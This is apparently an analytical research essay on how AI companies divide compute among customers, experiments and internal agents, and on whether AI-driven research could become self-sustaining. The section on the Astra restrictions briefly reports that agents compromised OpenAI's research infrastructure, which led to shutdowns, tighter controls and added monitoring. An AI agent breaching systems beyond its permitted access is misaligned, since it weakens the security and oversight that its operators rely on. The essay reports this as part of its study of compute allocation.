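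Ranking projects is quicker than comparing what each would gain from its last chip, and it suits large training runs, which need many chips at once. But it can deny a small project a few chips that it would have used better than the main projects did. A former senior OpenAI employee described a similar problem in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, saying it was "really difficult" to direct resources to other kinds of research. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to explore research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI. People who leave are more likely than those who stay to have lost arguments over compute, so their accounts show that some projects struggled to get it, but not whether OpenAI chose badly.

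For Google, the nearest public equivalent is the finance chief's remark on the cloud business getting half of the company's machine-learning compute. The remark gives one result of the decision but doesn't explain how Google reached it.

### What keeps compute from moving

Anthropic books much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it can divide today depends on an old forecast. Small errors in the forecast growth rate become large over that time. After 15 months, demand is 4.2 times as high if it grows by 10 per cent a month and 15 times as high if it grows by 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this problem a "cone of uncertainty" in December 2025. Muppidi and Huang quote him as saying that with a cone this wide, "it's hard to avoid making a mistake."

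Contracts make it expensive to overestimate demand. Tom's Hardware lists agreements that require Anthropic to pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips. An idle chip then costs almost as much as a busy one, and research is an obvious use for any surplus. If sales fall short of the forecast, R&D's share may rise without anyone deciding that research deserves more. To interpret such a rise, an outsider would need to know whether customers were waiting for capacity, as they were at Anthropic in early 2026, or the company had more chips than it could sell.

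A company that has booked too little compute can buy more on short notice, but at a higher price and only if someone has it to sell. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, which makes it harder for Anthropic to get enough capacity from them. Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

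A company that is short of compute has to ration it until new capacity arrives. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic limited free use and raised some prices when the popularity of its programming tool, Claude Code, left it short. Higher prices keep the customers who are willing to pay most. Rate limits, which cap how much each user can request in a given period, spread the shortage across more users but bring in no extra money. In both cases, the company's accounts don't show the unmet demand, so a small share of compute for serving customers can mean either that the company has few customers or that it is turning many requests away.

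#### Hours of the day and types of chip

Customer demand also varies by the hour. A hypothetical company might need 60,000 chips to serve customers at the busiest time and 42,000 on average. If it reserves 60,000, 30 per cent of that capacity is spare on average. Data generation, reinforcement learning rollouts and small experiments can use the spare capacity because they can stop and resume. A large pre-training run can't easily use it, since it needs thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months. If research used all the spare capacity, an analyst who counted all 60,000 chips as serving customers would overstate the compute used for serving by 43 per cent.

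Some chips also suit one kind of work better than another, even when they can run both. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Rao says the company moves work freely between the first three, and Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment* mentions custom compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip and help the company get more from this mixture. Still, the inference index described earlier implies that Nvidia's GB300 has a much bigger advantage over the H200 in agent work than in raw arithmetic. A company with both should therefore tend to serve customers on the GB300s and do its arithmetic-heavy training on the H200s. Moving a GB300 from serving to training gives up more inference than its H100-equivalents suggest.

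### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its research and then published figures on how its chips were used. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

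On 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI introduced a narrower restriction that required Astra to run in higher-security research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that many Astra workloads stayed on hold until teams could move them, and that safety and alignment work had priority.

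In the following week, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent and offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI gave no chip numbers, but these percentages are enough to work out the shares. If A is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others, then:

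0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B = 2.93 × A

Astra-class share = A ÷ (A + B) = 1 ÷ 3.93 ≈ 25%

Fall in the total = 0.592 × 25% × (1 − 0.85) ≈ 2%

| | Before 7 August | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The result isn't sensitive to rounding. If the offset was 80 per cent, Astra-class models had 27 per cent of the original allocation and the total fell by 3 per cent. If it was 90 per cent, they had 24 per cent and the total fell by 1 per cent. Without any increase for other models, the total would have fallen by 15 per cent.

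However, Astra-class work had already fallen after 20 July, so its starting share of a quarter may be well below normal. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of that work was testing safety and security improvements. Some of the August fall may therefore have come from tests that were ending anyway.

The rise in other models' allocation may also have had more than one cause. OpenAI was still clearing workloads one at a time after the July shutdown, so some might have resumed that week regardless of what happened to Astra. OpenAI describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution" and says researchers reported finding other uses for the compute. Substitution is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the rise, but one week of data from one company isn't enough to determine exactly how much.

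#### Limits on a single use

The two restrictions affected total reinforcement learning compute differently. The July shutdown disrupted a service that many reinforcement learning jobs shared, and the total fell. The August rules applied to one class of model, so researchers could still work on others. The data doesn't cover pre-training or serving, so some of the chips taken off reinforcement learning in July may have moved to those uses.

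When a limit reduces one use of compute, total compute use falls by that use's share of the total, multiplied by the fraction cut and by the fraction of the freed compute that isn't moved to other uses. Little will usually be left unused while companies are short of chips and must pay for them whether or not they use them. A cap on final training runs would free chips for experiments, and a cap on internal agents would free them for customers or training. The freed chips might do less valuable work, so progress could slow by more than total compute use fell.

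The voluntary restriction was meant to keep a potentially dangerous model inside secure environments, and work on that model did fall while teams moved it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses the August figures to show how little such a restriction achieves, because the compute went elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of the restriction as a way to slow research. A government that wanted to slow AI development as a whole would need to limit total R&D compute, or at least know where the chips went after it limited one use.

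OpenAI draws the milder conclusion that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how companies can best use restricted compute. This conclusion serves its interests, since it would lose less by redirecting chips than by leaving them idle. The idea could still make a limit more useful. For example, a company might have to give the freed chips to safety research, although someone would have to check that it did.

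Following safety rules can also use compute directly. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. In a fixed pool of 100 chips, about 83 could do the original work while 17 monitored it. An outsider who counted all 100 as research would miss the 17 used for monitoring.

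## Calculating what a shift does to the pace of progress

A company can speed up AI research by moving chips from serving customers to R&D. The gain depends mainly on how fast the company's compute is growing. It can also keep R&D compute the same and use more of it to run agents, which leaves less for experiments. The gain then depends on how heavily research relies on experiments, which is much less certain than the company's compute growth.

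### From customers to R&D

Let s be R&D's share of a company's compute, and suppose that total compute grows g-fold each year. Raising the share to s′ multiplies R&D compute by s′/s. Growth alone would have produced the same increase after t years, where gᵗ = s′/s, so:

t = ln(s′/s) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company that stopped serving customers and went from using half its compute for R&D to using all of it would gain ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 0.5 years.

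Anthropic's shift was smaller. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, R&D's minimum share rose from 51 to 66 per cent, or 1.29-fold, while the company's compute spending grew 3.84-fold, according to the figures in Tom's Hardware. The shift was therefore equivalent to ln 1.29 ÷ ln 3.84 = 0.19 years of spending growth, a little over two months. Assuming that free access cost nothing gives almost the same result. Growth in total spending accounted for most of the fivefold rise in Anthropic's R&D compute (3.84 × 1.29 ≈ 5).

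The formula uses growth in compute, and spending is only a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the improvement in chips' value for money at about 30 per cent a year, though it reports that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. If Anthropic's compute grew fivefold, its shift was worth 1.9 months. The choice between compute and spending matters more for OpenAI, whose R&D share fell from 74 to about 50 per cent in 2025. That set it back 3.4 months if g is its fourfold growth in compute, but 5.4 months if g is its 2.4-fold growth in spending.

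Shifting compute to R&D gives a one-time gain. On a logarithmic chart, the line for R&D compute moves up and then continues at its old slope. A company can't keep doing this, because R&D's share can't exceed 100 per cent. At its recent growth rate, Anthropic could gain at most another 3.7 months this way.

When growth slows, the same shift is worth more time, because growth alone would take longer to produce the same increase.

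| Yearly growth in total compute | R&D share from 50% to 100% | From 51% to 66% | From 66% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 2.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.8 months | 4.5 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 1.2-fold | 46 months | 17 months | 27 months |

These figures assume that the shift doesn't affect compute growth, but customers help pay for next year's chips. If a company doubles R&D's share and its compute growth then falls from fourfold to threefold a year, it loses the whole advantage after 2.4 years, or after one year if growth falls to twofold. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, so turning customers away would reduce its income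 almost immediately.

Investors could replace some of that income. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies have funded most of their spending with outside investment. But investors expect future sales, so a company that gave up its customers would find it harder to raise money.

### How long compute can keep growing

OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company uses a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent. The five largest developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, as well as other systems such as those that choose posts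 for social media feeds.

Epoch AI illustrates how long AI companies' compute could keep growing faster than the world's. If two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, they double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

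The world's compute can't triple every year for long either. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Once the leading companies used most of the world's chips, this spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Some investors were already worried about the debt funding the expansion, and NDTV Profit reports that shares in the compute providers CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30 per cent in October 2026.

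Growth in compute would probably slow gradually. Suppose spending stays flat after a year in which the world's compute tripled, while each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. The stock of compute then grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring the retirement of old chips. At 1.5-fold growth, moving from half to all compute for R&D is equivalent to 1.7 years of growth, more than three times as long as at OpenAI's recent rate.

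The slowdown itself could delay progress by more than that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR for the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Under OpenAI's reported projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if growth continued at its earlier rate. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

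Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits the discovery of better algorithms, so in their model agents can't make up for missing chips. They tested another part of the model by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent, and this held roughly across a 10,000-fold range. The gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, and if that continues, a compute slowdown would cause even longer delays.

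### From experiments to agents

Suppose the company keeps its R&D compute fixed and changes only how it uses that compute. Research input, R, is the amount of effective research the company does in a given period. In the simplest model, R depends on AI labour, L (the work the company's agents do), and experiment compute, E.

Suppose the company raises internal use from 3 to 30 per cent of its R&D compute. With the same models, this provides ten times as much AI labour. The share left for everything else falls from 97 to 70 per cent, so if all other uses shrink in proportion, experiments get 0.72 times as much compute as before.

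A Cobb–Douglas function, which economists often use to describe production, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With an exponent of 0.3 for labour:

R = L^0.3 × E^0.7 = 10^0.3 × 0.72^0.7 ≈ 2.0 × 0.8 ≈ 1.6

Research input grows to about 1.6 times its old level. If experiments alone set the pace, R equals E and research input falls to 0.72 times its old level. The same decision can make research much faster or much slower, depending on how agents and experiments work together.

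Under this Cobb–Douglas function, research input is highest when internal use takes 30 per cent of R&D compute, the same as the labour exponent. Raising internal use from 3 to 10 per cent brings most of the gain, making research input 1.36 times as large. At 50 per cent, which is past the best point, research input is 1.46 times its level at 3 per cent.

The exponent of 0.3 needs justification. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which is close to 0.3 but covers human labour. If a company deliberately spends 3 per cent on agents, the same rule gives AI labour an exponent of only 0.03. Raising that share to 30 per cent would then reduce research input to 0.78 of its former level.

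A tenfold increase in internal use is therefore worthwhile only if the company was giving agents too little compute or the agents have since become more useful. Both are plausible when models improve every few months and companies are still learning how to use them.

#### When one input can't easily replace the other

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function includes both results as special cases:

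R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and L and E are measured relative to their levels before the shift. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, and as σ approaches zero the scarcer input alone determines the pace of progress.

For example, at σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. With a weight of 0.3 on labour, research input after the shift is 1 ÷ (0.3/10 + 0.7/0.72) = 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97) = 1. The extra AI labour just offsets the lost experiments, so the company gains nothing.

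| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after the shift | Most that unlimited AI labour could achieve with experiments unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.59 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.38 | No limit |

The last column shows why σ matters to forecasts. When σ is below 1, adding agents can increase research input only up to a limit. At 0.5, even unlimited free AI labour would increase it by only 43 per cent. Evidence on the true value of σ is weak. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, reaches opposite answers with two models.

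#### Adding people and better models

OpenAI has made a much larger proportional shift than the one in the example. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a model announcement from July, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. If AI were the only labour, the Cobb–Douglas function would imply that research input roughly quadrupled, because 100^0.3 is about 4. This exaggerates the gain, because people were still doing much of the work when agents were barely used. OpenAI also cautions that such usage figures don't measure research progress.

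To account for human labour, let f be the fraction of research labour that agents supply before the shift. When AI labour grows tenfold and human labour stays the same, total labour becomes (1 − f) + 10f times its former level. If agents initially supply 20 per cent of the labour, total labour grows 2.8-fold, but research input rises by only 8 per cent under the Cobb–Douglas function.

The next table also shows results for a labour exponent of 0.67, which Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI.

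| Agents' share of labour before the shift | Cobb–Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | Cobb–Douglas, labour exponent 0.67 | CES, σ = 0.5, labour weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 1.79 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1.59 | 4.20 | 1.00 |

With an exponent of 0.3, the shift speeds up progress only if agents already supply at least 13 per cent of research labour. That share can't be estimated from agent hours, because they are a poor measure of how much human work agents replace.

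A better model gets more work out of each unit of inference. Cunningham and colleagues express this improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. A rough estimate based on a 2023 survey implies that one extra point lets the same inference do 16 to 35 per cent more work, so an improvement of two to five points would double what the agents accomplish.

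If agents supplied 20 per cent of labour, doubling their work in this way would raise research input by 6 per cent without taking any chips from experiments. With the better model, shifting to 30 per cent internal use would also add 21 per cent to research input instead of 8 per cent. A company should therefore give agents more compute as they improve, even if the same allocation would have been wasteful a year earlier.

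### From research input to capability

Research raises algorithmic efficiency, A, so training a model to a given level takes less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The broader estimates they cite range from threefold to tenfold a year.

A standard model of how research produces new ideas describes the speed of these improvements:

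dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant k sets the scale, λ measures how much extra research in the same period helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. If research input doubles permanently, A will eventually be 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, and Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research input.

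The simplest case sets both λ and β to 1, so dA/dt = k × R. If research input triples each year, so does efficiency. Suppose a company doubles its research input once and then lets it triple each year as before. Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third, and then its growth settles back to threefold a year. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been without the doubling.

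The time formula therefore also works for research input, with g as its yearly growth. If research input triples each year, the shift from 3 to 30 per cent internal use gains the company five months when it multiplies research input by 1.6, and about one month when it raises research input by 8 per cent. If experiments alone set the pace, the company loses three and a half months.

#### Both shifts in index points

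Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Doubling effective compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points.

Raising R&D's share of compute from half to all doubles training compute, which adds 4.5 points to the index. It also doubles experiment compute. With an exponent of 0.7 for experiments and no change in labour, that raises research input 1.6-fold and eventually adds another 3.2 points. If training compute normally quadruples and efficiency triples each year, the index rises by about 16 points a year, so the total gain of 7.7 points equals 5.7 months of progress, close to the six months from the simple formula.

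Shifting compute from experiments to agents adds about 3 points if research input becomes 1.6 times as large and the company keeps its final training run at full size. If it also cuts that run to 0.72 of its former size, it loses 2.1 points, which leaves a gain of less than one point. If the final run takes a tenth of R&D compute, keeping it at full size reduces experiments to 0.69 of their former size instead of 0.72, and research input becomes 1.5 times as large instead of 1.6.

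### When a feedback loop would sustain itself

Better models do more research, and more research produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln A > 1

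The return to research, λ/β, is about 1, and the last term is 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point improvement in the model must increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Below that level, diminishing returns outweigh the added research effort, and progress slows when outside inputs stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the experience of Anthropic's engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This makes the product of the three terms about 0.56.

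This estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the effect, and experiments don't run faster when engineers work faster. If labour has an exponent of 0.3, multiplying labour by four multiplies research input by only 1.5, or 2.6 per cent per point, and the product falls to 0.17.

The split of compute provides another estimate of the gain in research effort per ECI point. If the company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, this gain equals γ × S, where S is the share of R&D spending that goes to inference for agents. The factor γ measures how much a better model adds to the work from each unit of inference. It is between 0.15 and 0.3 according to the 2023 survey.

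| Agents' share of R&D spending | Research effort gained per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5–0.9% | 0.03–0.06 |
| 30% | 4.5–9% | 0.3–0.6 |
| 51% | 8–15% | 0.5–1.0 |

Even with γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its R&D budget, including salaries, on agents to reach the threshold. With γ at 0.15, the product would be just under 1 even if the whole budget went to agents. A company that spends a few per cent on agents therefore seems far from a self-sustaining loop.

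That conclusion would be wrong if the company should already be spending far more on agents. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that spending on agents has recently been catching up with their usefulness, so S may understate how much they contribute. The value of γ is also uncertain because it combines two studies that used different tasks and older models. Still, if internal use keeps rising while companies have other good uses for the chips, that would be evidence the loop is getting stronger.

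A loop below the threshold still increases the effect of a one-time shift. If the product is P, the loop raises the eventual effect on efficiency to the power 1/(1 − P). A 1.6-fold increase in research input would eventually raise efficiency 1.7-fold at P = 0.17 and 2.9-fold at P = 0.56.

The product can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably rising, because recent models have improved research productivity much more than early ones did. But an acceleration could start and then fade if agents can improve only part of the training process. If training involves two steps that cost the same and agents can improve only one, then even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip.

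An acceleration might also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, with much less progress in other abilities. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the calculation.

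Revenue adds a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues' full condition includes this loop, so the research loop doesn't have to reach the threshold on its own. A company that moves chips from serving customers to running more agents may strengthen the research loop but weaken the revenue loop that pays for its chips.

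## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute

Moving chips from experiments to agents speeds up research only if the agents can make do with fewer experiments. In the earlier example, the shift more than doubled research input at an elasticity of substitution of 2 and cut it by over a quarter at an elasticity near zero. People who study AI progress disagree about which value is closer to the truth, and the published data fit both.

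### The case that experiments set the pace

A test on a small model may not show whether a new training method will work in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others (2025), who found that pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to a 98-fold gain at large scale and less than an eightfold gain at small scale, so researchers who ran only small tests would have missed most of the gain.

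In the extreme case, better algorithms eventually stop adding capability unless training compute also grows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

Large tests also get more expensive as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count the informative tests a company can run as:

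E = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x measures how much smaller than the largest training run a test can be and still predict the result at full size. If a company has as much compute for research as for its largest training run, it can run one full-size test, or 1,000 tests if a thousandth of full size is enough. A company that triples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can still run only the same number of these tests.

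AI agents worsen the shortage of experiment compute because they use chips that could run experiments, and they produce more ideas that need testing. OpenAI expects that compute may limit its research more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

### The case that labour can save compute

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that ordinary improvements in AI software could lead to further improvements and quickly produce very powerful AI. With a fixed number of chips, this would require AI researchers to get more out of each chip.

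Researchers can get more from scarce compute by choosing better experiments. If one test in ten finds an improvement and better judgement raises that to one in five, the company finds twice as many improvements with the same chips. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its models with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than staff 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. These percentages don't measure how much better the decisions were, so they can't be converted into an amount of compute saved.

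AI researchers might also learn more from small tests. If they could predict a full-size result from a test at a ten-thousandth of the size instead of a thousandth, x would rise tenfold, and so would the number of tests they could run. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. This assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting large results from small ones, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

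Fewer bugs would save compute as well. If a fifth of experiment compute goes to runs that fail because of coding mistakes, halving the mistakes would raise useful experiment compute by 12.5 per cent. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that, as far as it knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. But agents aren't reliable at debugging yet. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) show low pass rates on complex debugging problems.

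Finally, better code can reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. The earlier shift from 3 to 30 per cent internal use would reduce the compute available for experiments by 28 per cent. Making up for that would require about 33 such improvements, each cutting the compute needed per experiment by 1 per cent.

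People have achieved much larger savings on a small model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each 1 per cent gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. If it held for the whole contest, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work. Labour replaced compute here, but small models take little compute to test, and improvements to them may not carry over to large ones.

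### How each side answers the other

People who expect a compute bottleneck can reply that more efficient code doesn't let a company run more of the tests that matter. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes research compute and training compute more effective by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A company could put all the saved compute into tests by shrinking its final training run, but it would give up some of the capability it was trying to gain.

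In response to the evidence on scale, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that work best in large models because they were building larger models every year. If their compute had stayed fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suited their existing chips. Past data can't test this because leading developers kept increasing their compute.

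Some of the savings also have a limit. If one test in five already succeeds, perfect judgement about which tests to run can produce at most five times as many improvements from the same number of tests. If bugs waste a fifth of experiment compute, removing them all increases useful compute by 25 per cent. Agents may therefore replace experiments easily at first but with much more difficulty later. No single elasticity of substitution would then describe the process, and a high estimate from the early stage would make later progress look too easy.

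Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent makes the easy improvements, and further gains become harder to reach. METR ran a similar test by giving six AI models an already well-optimised version of the NanoGPT code and a budget of up to $10,000. METR estimates that paying people to speed up training costs $2,500 per percentage point, so $10,000 would have paid for a speedup of about 4 per cent. The Decoder describes the agents' contributions so far as small.

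### What company data show about substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices that companies had already made. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. If it can't, they should have kept the two closer to a fixed proportion. The basic equation is:

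ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a commercial database and compute prices from cloud rental rates. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

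This equation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute. When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments (E in the formula above), the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

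The same history can produce both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company buys 300 times as much research compute per researcher, and its training runs become 1,000 times as large.

| | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls 10-fold | Rises 100-fold |
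| Amount per researcher | Rises 300-fold | Falls 3.3-fold |
| Elasticity in the example | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| Whitfill and Wu's estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |

In the first column, the company buys far more compute when the price falls, so compute seems to replace labour well. In the second, the price of an experiment rises 100-fold but the company cuts back only 3.3-fold, so it seems to have no good alternative.

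#### Why the data can't settle it

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that journalists had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates imply a much higher ratio, with OpenAI using about nine times as much compute for other R&D as for final training runs, but a constant error does little harm because it drops out of the equation. A change in the ratio over time would matter a great deal, because with a fixed ratio the second version assumes that a company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year.

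The assumption causes another problem in the second version, which adds training compute to the right-hand side of the equation. Research compute, on the left, is calculated from training compute, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides and makes the two sides look related. This can lower the estimated elasticity even if compute and labour are good substitutes.

This weakens an argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu observe that if the first version were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Errors in the training figures could explain at least part of that change. Whitfill and Wu also say the first version has better data. However, it ignores the fact that testing ideas for larger models takes more compute.

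More observations from the same four companies might not help much. Wages, training compute and the computing power that a dollar buys all rose over the period, so there are few years in which one moved without the others. Anthropic and DeepSeek have only a few years of data each. Companies also choose their staff and compute together, based on the same expectations about what research will pay off, so the effect of those expectations may look like the effect of prices. The two versions of the equation gave opposite results in all the checks Whitfill and Wu ran, which suggests that the choice of version matters more than any single data point.

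Even a precise estimate would apply only to human researchers, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research in these years. AI agents might make up for scarce experiments better than people do if they can analyse every failed run in detail, or worse if their ideas need more testing.

Which of the two results is right matters most for forecasts in which AI improves itself without extra chips. If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then also have caused an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the return to research (λ/β in the earlier section) to be above 1. The estimates there were 0.95 and about 1, so easy substitution would make an explosion possible without making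 it likely.

### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, do not have to choose between the two versions, because their measure of research effort gained per index point already includes any delays from a shortage of experiments. The elasticity of substitution still affects forecasts, because it determines how quickly the gain per point shrinks as experiments become the bottleneck.

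Reports from Anthropic's engineers suggest that gain was about 9 per cent, short of the 15 per cent needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. At that threshold, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

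The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the engineers' 9 per cent would be enough. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18 per cent. The threshold would also be higher if research input more than tripled each year, and the recent surge in agent use suggests that input is growing that fast.

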